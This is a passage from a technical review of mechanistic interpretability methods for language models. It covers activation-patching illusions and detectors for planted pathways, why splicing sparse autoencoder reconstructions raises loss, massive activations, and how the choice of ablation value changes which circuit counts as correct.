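- In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return one answer.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the third unit of the copying network, which does carry the signal. When they remove the ignored part of that direction, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test seems to reject a correct answer. But the effect is this small because they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaled to length 1, it moves the output from 1 to 5. What remains of the illusory direction does the same when rescaled, because the network has a single output and only one direction affects it.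 The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though for a different reason from the one Wu and colleagues give.

The objection about factual recall is strong, but the one about accuracy is weaker because several components of the IOI circuit carry the same signal, so one of them could matter even if it changes few predictions on its own. The best evidence for an illusion is that Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, since a random layer can't have learned anything about names. They admit, however, that the real layer could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and that the field has no agreed definition of a true explanation to settle the question.

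### Planting pathways in real models

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful patches work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding their own pathways to four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each added unit activates only if the input to a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt. The added units therefore leave the model's normal answers unchanged, but an intervention can activate them.

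The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen count a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer but no longer does so when they switch off the planted pathways.

They then tested whether detectors could pick out these cases among all the successful patches. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two of the detectors measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. One measures the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other measures the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest (local PCA).

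Liu and Chen's own detector looks at the layers after the patch. It reruns the model with each later MLP neuron limited to the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and calculates

hidden-pathway contribution = lead lost by the chosen answer / typical lead in natural runs

A large value means the answer depended on neurons outside their usual range. A variant first moves each layer's activation to the flat surface through its neighbouring natural activations. The ranges below cover all four models.

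| Detector | Task | Pathway visible in single neurons | Every neuron within its normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | Gender | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Distance from natural activations | Agreement | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons | Gender | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Limiting later neurons | Agreement | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projecting, then limiting | Gender | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |
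| Projecting, then limiting | Agreement | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance from natural activations did worse than guessing in every model, scoring 0.21 to 0.46. Patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. The result may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, but it shows that a patched activation can look normal and still mislead.

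The test on later layers scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. These high scores are partly built into the setup, because for planted units that are normally silent, limiting each neuron to its natural range is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen define the right answer. The harder case spreads the pathway over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its range, so only the combination is unnatural. In that case, the basic test often scored close to chance. Projection helped on most models and tasks but failed on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

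These results count against software that judges a patch by distance and effect size, such as *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers. The library flags a patched activation more than 2 units from the average, using a distance that allows for the usual spread in each direction. It calls a flagged patch pernicious if the effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise. But a genuine patch should also have a large effect. The distance threshold also looks too low, because this distance grows with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions, a typical distance is about 28, so the library would flag almost every activation unless its code rescales the distance.

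Liu and Chen also found that optimisation finds the planted pathways. When they trained DAS on models with pathways visible in single neurons, those pathways supplied most of the winning margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the gender task. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction, at least when an easier pathway exists.

### Unmodified models and ordinary ablation

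Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore also ran the basic test on the original models and counted successes in which out-of-range neurons supplied more than a typical natural lead. The share was 0.0% for whole-activation patches in every model and task, and at most 0.8% for mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS.

They also ran a restricted DAS that could not use the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of these main directions excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes relied on out-of-range neurons. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, though only about 6% of attempts succeeded on the agreement task and 3% on the gender task. On agreement, 49 of 154 successes relied on out-of-range neurons with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded.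 On gender, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these suspicious successes came from patches at the final token after layer 20, where whole-activation patches produced none.

Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Limiting neurons may also trigger responses in later layers that distort the measurement. The near-zero figures for the other models don't rule out wrong-mechanism successes, because the test can miss them. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of these successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The test also didn't cover attention heads or earlier token positions.

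Most of this evidence concerns patches to part of an activation. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe requires a patch that separates directions within a component, and the Qwen candidates come from a search for such directions. Grant and colleagues measured mean-difference vectors, SAE copies and DAS, not zero, mean or resample ablation of a whole component. These results therefore do not prove that ordinary ablation gives false circuits.

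Liu and Chen's 0.0% for whole activations is the result most relevant to ordinary patching, and it is reassuring. But their patches replaced the residual stream at one position with its value from a closely matched prompt, which is about the mildest intervention available. They didn't test zero, mean or resample ablation. For those methods, the main evidence of misleading results is still spoofing and self-repair. The backup name movers show that removing whole heads can activate a little-used pathway, although in that case the pathway hides a component's importance rather than making an unimportant component look important.

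### Moving activations back towards natural ones

One response is to correct the patched activation before the model continues. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the type of network used to generate images, on one billion residual-stream activations. To correct an activation, they mix it with an equal share of random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the intended change.

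One use of this correction is in steering, which adds a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, corrected activations gave more fluent text at the same strength of the intended concept. Activations that the method generated from pure noise were closer to real ones than SAE reconstructions were, with a Fréchet distance (a comparison of means and spreads) of 5.93 against 6.91. The distance between two samples of real activations was 2.60.

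The diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, so it can repair unseen values and combinations within an activation but can't detect a mismatch with the rest of the run. Even if the repair makes the text more fluent, the language model may not have produced that text by its usual mechanism.

Other methods replace the straight line between two activations with a curve through natural ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line steering tends to push a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along a fitted curve keeps them closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits such curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The curves lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, and the remaining dimensions keep their values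 from the original input. The steered activation still combines coordinates from two sources, so Grant and colleagues' argument about such combinations applies to it.

An artificial activation may behave differently from a real one even if it matches the overall statistics of natural activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that later layers pull nearby activations towards the regions where natural activations lie, and that this distinguishes natural activations from synthetic ones with a similar distribution. If so, the network corrects some small disturbances.

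Researchers can also discourage unnatural activations while learning the patch. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty instead of the usual objective reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Adding a small amount of the penalty to Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model also brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

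Liu and Chen apply their penalty to the layers after the patch, where the planted pathways act. On the gender task in GPT-2, with pathways visible in single neurons, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly switched to the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made successes less common, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

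## Why does loss rise when sparse autoencoder reconstructions are spliced in?

Researchers usually replace an activation to remove something. Replacing it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction should ideally change nothing, but the model still gets worse at predicting text. The reconstructions are imperfect, and a set of them differs from a set of natural activations more than two natural sets differ from each other. However, the increase in loss is not simply proportional to the size of the reconstruction error, and a common way of scoring that increase depends on another ablation.

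### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these features.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a fixed vector, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

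z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, b and b_enc are constant vectors, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, and one of Gao and colleagues' dictionaries for it has 131,072 features. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes.

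The second term also makes the learned feature strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with a true strength of 10, and the SAE learns a strength of z. The training loss is then (10 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 10 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the SAE learns a strength of 9, so its reconstruction is too small even though it has found the right feature. When Gao and colleagues kept the active features of such an SAE and adjusted only their strengths, both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions improved.

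Newer designs avoid the penalty on strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty at all. A JumpReLU SAE sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Splicing in the copy

To test an SAE, a researcher runs the language model up to the layer in question, replaces the activation x with x̂ at every token, and lets the later layers run on. The splice cost is the resulting rise in cross-entropy loss:

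splice cost = loss with x̂ − loss with x

Splicing in the reconstruction x̂ is a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms, because x̂ depends on the current input. For an SAE on the residual stream, it is also a large intervention, because the later layers receive only x̂.

A reconstruction with a small squared error can still raise the loss substantially when it is spliced in. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the later layers compute five times the second number. Reconstructing it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of only 1 but changes the output from 5 to 0.

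| Copy | Squared error | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: (10, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| Loses the second number: (10, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Shrinks the first number: (7, 1) | 9 | 5 |

A reconstruction with a smaller squared error can damage the model's output more than one with a larger error. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to the usual training objective. An SAE has a limited number of features, and minimizing squared error favors using them to represent whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the model uses that variation.

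Within one family of SAEs, squared error is a fair guide to how much the reconstructions damage the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, both fell in a regular way as the dictionaries grew. Squared error is a worse guide for comparing different designs, since TopK SAEs did less damage than other kinds with the same squared error.

### Loss recovered depends on an ablation

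A splice cost of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own, so many papers turn it into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

The ablated loss comes from replacing the whole activation, usually with zeros. A perfect copy scores 100%, and a copy no better than the ablation scores 0%. (The measure of the same name in causal scrubbing uses shuffled answers instead of an ablation.)

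Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the SAE spliced in and 13 when zeros replace the activation. The score is 10/11, or 91%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 7, the score for the same SAE is 4/5, or 80%. A more destructive ablation raises the score because the same increase in loss from splicing is a smaller fraction of the increase from ablation.

Zero ablation of the residual stream is about as destructive as an ablation can be, because it erases everything the model has computed so far. An SAE can therefore score well against this baseline even when splicing it in makes the model much worse. In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If zero ablation added 10 to the loss, the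 missing 1.8% would be a rise of 0.18. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a rise of about that size can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute for this reason. It is a better scale for a capable model, but it requires a curve relating loss to compute for models of the same kind, which outsiders often don't have.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses the older score, loss recovered relative to zero ablation, to evaluate SAEs with far fewer learned decoder values. The most compressed version for Qwen2.5-3B has 293 times fewer of these values than an ordinary SAE and keeps 84% of its score. The corresponding rise in loss depends on the losses used to calculate the score. With the illustrative losses above, keeping 84% of a 91% score would raise the spliced loss from 3 to 4.6, making the increase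 caused by splicing 2.6 times as large.

Replacing zeros with means would lower the score, but it would still be a ratio relative to an arbitrary ablation. The clean and spliced losses are more informative, and readers can compute the ratio from them if the paper also gives the ablated loss.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the size of the error alone explains the damage. The test replaces x with a random point as far from x as the copy x̂ is, much like the size-matched null for block ablation. For SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream, the copies changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap in the residual stream remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so errors accumulating across the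 text can't explain it. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in just the directions that affect the model's predictions.

The other possibility is that the random points raised the loss unusually little. Suppose activations have 100 coordinates but vary almost entirely along one of them. A random direction has, on average, only 1% of its squared length along that coordinate, so a random error mostly moves the activation in directions that probably have little effect on the model's output. An SAE's error is far more likely to lie along directions in which activations vary.

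Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with a more realistic baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two activations in each pair as the direction of the random error. Using differences between pairs of real activations gave much the same result.

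An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline moved the activation x towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim point out that this subtracts part of x, which does more damage than adding something unrelated. An SAE error need not subtract any of x, so they left x out of their own baseline.

They first confirmed Gurnee's result for ordinary random directions. The new baseline's average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs at several sparsity levels. They conclude that the errors no longer look pathological, but stress that the match varies considerably between layers for reasons they can't explain. A later summary that the effect "disappears" is therefore a little too strong.

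The reply's main point, that most of the anomaly came from the baseline, is convincing. But splicing in the reconstructions still raises loss by the same amount. A typical error as large as the reconstruction error, in directions where activations vary, also raises loss.

There is also some evidence that matching these statistics isn't enough to imitate a real activation. Real activations often sit on plateaus, where changes have little effect on the output until they pass a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built by adding up SAE features behaved more like real ones when the features were chosen to have realistic statistics and geometry, but still lacked the plateaus. So a sum of plausible features may be missing something that later layers respond to, in addition to the features the SAE has left out.

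### What the error contains

If an SAE fails to learn some direction at all, its error includes the activation's component along that direction, and a linear map of the activation can predict that part exactly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this to split the error in two:

x − x̂ = linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, from the activation x, and the nonlinear error is the rest. The linear map was fitted on about 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variance in size explained for most SAEs.

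Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. It would produce a linear error, since a reconstruction that is always 10% too small has an error proportional to the activation x. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only around 0.5 with x.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, larger SAEs had less linear error, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. They suggest that the linear error contains features that a larger SAE would eventually learn, and that much of the nonlinear error does not. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each kind of error separately. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are consistent with their suggestion, but small.

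A better encoder didn't help much either. Engels and colleagues kept the feature directions fixed and searched for better feature strengths for each activation. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

Both parts of the reconstruction error contribute to the rise in loss. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear error stays constant as SAEs grow, larger SAEs will reduce the rise in loss only up to a point.

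### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of nine models and measured how much the loss rose when the reconstructions were spliced in. They also tested a version in which one dominant direction bypasses the SAE.

| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Clean loss | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass | Reduction |
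|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
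| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

A loss increase of 0.080 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the actual next token falls by about 8%, and an increase of 0.238 means a fall of about 21%. These SAEs are small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and larger ones would probably raise the loss less. The figures come from one trained SAE per model.

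The dominant direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token in the text. Early MLP layers produce them, and they cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens. They are so large that they account for most of the variance in the residual stream, and nearly all of that variance lies along the first principal component. The table's second column gives this component's share of the variance.

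This makes the usual measure of SAE quality, variance explained, close to useless in some models. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w × unexplained share along it + (1 − w) × unexplained share elsewhere

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and the second has a tiny weight, 1 − w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this weight is about 0.0011. The SAE leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, but that is only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.04%, of the total variance, so the reported explained variance is 99.96%. Gemma-2-9B's SAE explains only 93.3% of the total variance, yet splicing in its reconstructions raises loss less than in Qwen-2.5-7B. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction doesn't predict the rise in loss across models either. It is only 11% in Pythia-70M,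 where loss rises more than twice as much as in Gemma-2-9B.

The massive activations also use up features. At the tokens where they occur, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation. To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant component before the SAE, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back unchanged afterwards.

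Bypassing the dominant direction helps Qwen far more than the other models, apparently because it frees more of the SAE's active features. Even at ordinary tokens, Qwen's SAE used about 27 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with the dominant one, compared with about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. The bypass also gives the SAE one extra number to work with, but when Delisle and Tan reduced the active features to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstructing the rest of the activation.

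Massive activations account for a large part of the loss increase from splicing in one model and a modest part in the others. In Pythia-6.9B, the bypass reduced the loss increase by 10.6% but reduced the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction by only 1.9%. This is another case in which reconstruction error and loss do not change in proportion.

Some published SAEs avoid the problem in how they prepare the data. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every activation to the same length, which shrinks the massive ones. For those SAEs, the unexplained share is nearly the same with or without the dominant direction.

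### Training on the model's predictions

Another remedy is to train the SAE on what researchers actually want it to preserve. In end-to-end training, Braun and colleagues drop the squared error, splice the copy into the frozen model during training, and minimise

KL divergence between the spliced and original predictions + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

In GPT-2 small, splicing in an end-to-end SAE raised loss by less than 45% as much as splicing in a standard SAE with the same number of active features. To keep the increase to 0.145, a standard SAE needed 69 active features per token, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

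The end-to-end reconstructions produced activations much further from the originals in every later layer, although the final predictions were similar. The model may therefore have computed those predictions differently. The fitted constants in optimal ablation raise a similar worry. To address this, Braun and colleagues added a third term to the training loss that penalises differences in the later layers' activations. With this term, splicing in an SAE with 37 active features raised the model's loss by 0.125, and the SAE's errors in the later layers were about as small as a standard SAE's.

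A smaller rise in loss doesn't mean that each feature has a larger effect on the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along single feature directions and found that features from end-to-end SAEs changed the output no more than features from standard SAEs. Features from the end-to-end version without the third term had the least effect. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features' directions may be spread too evenly through the space, like the random directions in Gurnee's test.

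Full end-to-end training may not be necessary. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the increase in loss from splicing by 20 to 50%, and mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, except for the sparsest SAEs.

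Researchers can also keep the SAE fixed and change the language model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes small updates to the model's weights that make it work better with the SAE. As with retraining a classifier on masked images, the weakness is that the experiment then tests a different network.

Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE, adapting the model and adding a small linear correction after the SAE each reduced the increase in loss, but that combining them added little further benefit. A rank-2 correction to the SAE achieved over half the benefit of full fine-tuning, so much of the avoidable increase seems to have one simple source. That source is probably not just the dominant direction, since bypassing that direction reduced the increase by only 7.8% in Pythia-160M and 4.7% in Gemma-2-2B, both of which Karvonen also used. The two studies used different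 SAEs, though, so the comparison is rough.

At least half of the increase in loss remained after fine-tuning. In a set of tests called SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs had features that matched known concepts better and separated related facts more cleanly, but did worse at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier.

### Ablating one feature

Researchers splice in SAEs largely to ablate individual features, which tend to have narrower effects than other parts of an activation. Gao and colleagues measured how widely an ablation's effect spread over the logits of the current and following tokens. In GPT-2 small, ablating one SAE feature had an effect equivalent to changing 10 to 14% of those logits, compared with 60% for ablating one coordinate of the residual stream.

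Such an experiment needs a decision about the SAE's error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation as an exact sum,

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where fᵢ is a feature's strength, vᵢ is its direction, and ε is the error, x − x̂. Adding the error back makes the splice cost zero. A researcher can then ablate feature j in either of two ways:

| Error term | Activation after zeroing feature j | Proper comparison |
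|---|---|---|
| Kept | x − fⱼvⱼ | The original model |
| Dropped | x̂ − fⱼvⱼ | The model with the full copy spliced in |

If a feature is zeroed in the spliced model, comparing the resulting loss with the original model's overstates the feature's effect, because the difference includes the loss added by splicing. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, splicing in the reconstruction without its error term raises it to 3, and zeroing a feature as well raises it to 3.1. The feature's effect is 0.1, but comparing with the original model would give 1.1, of which 1 comes from splicing.

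Even with the proper comparison, dropping the error means testing the feature in a damaged model, where later layers may depend on the feature more or less than usual. Keeping the error avoids this. Li and Subramani keep it when they repeat their circuit experiments with SAE features, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also keep it in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Delisle and Tan drop the error when they rank features and compare the result with the spliced model.

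Keeping the error can also leave an ablation incomplete, because the error can contain part of the feature. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the feature's true strength was 10 and the SAE assigned it 9, so zeroing the feature removes 9 and leaves 1 in the error term.

Marks and colleagues treat reconstruction errors like features, as components they can include in a circuit or ablate. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Ablating the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit of features could be, while ablating the attention and MLP output errors did less harm. The residual stream errors therefore contain information that the model depends on and no feature captures. But the errors alone were not enough for subject-verb agreement, since removing a few features eliminated the model's performance even with every error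 term in place.

### Does zero mean that the feature is absent?

Zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head, but it is the most common value for an SAE feature. In a TopK SAE with 3,072 features, 64 of them active, about 98% of the strengths are zero at any given token, so setting a strength to zero seems like a natural way to represent an input without that feature. Even with every strength set to zero, the activation isn't zero, because the constant b and any retained error remain.

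Zero and mean ablation also have nearly the same effect on a rare feature. If a feature has a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.05. Where the feature is active, zero ablation removes 5 and mean ablation removes 4.95. Where it is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing and mean ablation adds 0.05.

Zero ablation and mean ablation have different effects when a feature is active on every prompt in the reference distribution. Marks and colleagues set features to zero when they have only single inputs, but for their circuits they set each feature to its mean at its position in a sentence template. A feature that marks the subject of the sentence might be active at the subject's position in every prompt. Mean ablation would then preserve the feature, while zero ablation would remove it.

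Zeroing a strongly active feature can still have little effect. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method for finding relevant features ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Zeroing the top-ranked feature changed the activation four times as much as zeroing the other, but hardly changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, but the pattern held across four models. Gradients correctly predicted whether zeroing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97% of cases, while predictions based on how the feature and the answer varied together were correct in only 17 to 35%.

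Zero ablation is most misleading when features work in combination. Suppose an activation is (12, 0), and the SAE builds it from two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a strength of 10. Their second coordinates cancel. Zeroing the first feature leaves (6, −8), which halves the original signal and adds a large second coordinate. Zeroing both leaves (0, 0). Most of the damage from zeroing one feature could therefore be spoofing, even though the replacement value is zero.

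Delisle and Tan found this pattern in the features that rebuild the dominant direction. An SAE can represent that direction with many different sets of features, as long as their other components cancel, and each training run arrives at a different set. These features rank highest by the damage that zeroing them causes. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

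To see where the damage came from, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen, this did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The dominant signal was intact, so most of the measured importance came from the broken cancellation.

The ranking also worked poorly in practice. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by copying their strengths from another sentence. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they first excluded features even slightly aligned with the dominant direction, which made up at most 4% of the dictionary, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

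They also ranked the features using other replacement values. Ordinary resampling draws the replacement from all of a feature's values, including its many zeros. Active-only resampling leaves zeros unchanged and replaces a positive strength with another positive one. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other training runs.

| Model | Zero | Mean | Ordinary resampling | Active-only resampling |
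|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 39.5% | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 86.5% | 73.0% | 90.0% |

Except in GPT-2, the resampling figures cover only a selection of the features, so small differences between columns mean little. In most models, though, the last column differs from the others by much more. For a feature that is usually inactive, an ordinary draw is usually zero, so ordinary resampling mostly repeats zero ablation and occasionally inserts the feature where it doesn't belong. Active-only resampling never switches a feature off, so it tests whether the model depends on how strongly the feature is active. A model might need a feature to be present without being sensitive to its exact strength. The higher figures show that this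 ranking is more repeatable, not that it is a better measure of what happens when the feature is absent.

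## Is there one correct replacement value?

Active-only resampling ranked SAE features more repeatably than zero ablation did, but a repeatable ranking isn't necessarily correct. Researchers disagree about whether there is one correct replacement value. Li and Janson argue that a well-defined notion of importance determines one replacement, while Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the task, because changing the replacement changes the question.

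### Importance as unavoidable loss

Li and Janson define a component's importance as the smallest possible increase in loss when the component passes no information about the input to later layers. Optimal ablation measures this increase.

This definition gives a single optimal score, but more than one replacement value can achieve it. In the earlier two-component example, component 1 outputs 4 or 6 and the later layers compute (h − 5)², so inserting either 4 or 6 achieves the optimal score of 0. The score also depends on whether the researcher may fit a separate constant for each token position, and that choice can change a part's classification from dispensable to essential.

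### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues give an example from Tracr, which compiles small programs into transformer weights. At each position, their X-Proportion model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the text "xaxx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

The model has two layers, but the program uses only the first MLP layer and the second layer's attention head. One connection runs straight from the input to that head and carries vectors that encode both the character and its position. The head uses only the position, which indicates which characters came earlier.

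Position doesn't depend on the text, since the third token is third in every input. Resampling therefore puts the same position information back, and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation erases the position information, and the head can no longer do its job. Miller and colleagues describe these two cases, and the same reasoning extends to the other replacements:

| Value placed on the connection | Position information | Does the circuit need the connection? |
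|---|---|---|
| Zero | Lost | Yes |
| Activation from another input, same position | Kept | No |
| Mean for each position | Kept | No |
| One mean over all positions | Lost | Yes |
| Fitted constant for each position | Kept | No |
| One fitted constant for all positions | Lost | Yes |

The circuit that includes the connection is correct for a researcher who wants everything the model needs to compute the proportion, while the circuit without it is correct for one who wants only the parts that respond to the text. Li and Janson's measure can produce either circuit, depending on how many constants the researcher fits.

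This ambiguity affected a 2023 comparison of circuit search methods. Arthur Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation, but tested three methods that use or approximate resampling. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and made every method search over connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

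Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation for an IOI circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that takes this decision as given. In the comments on their forum post, a reader objected that mean ablation using averages over ordinary web text would also remove the decision, and the respondent conceded the point. "Mean ablation" therefore specifies a question only when the researcher names the distribution used to compute the mean.

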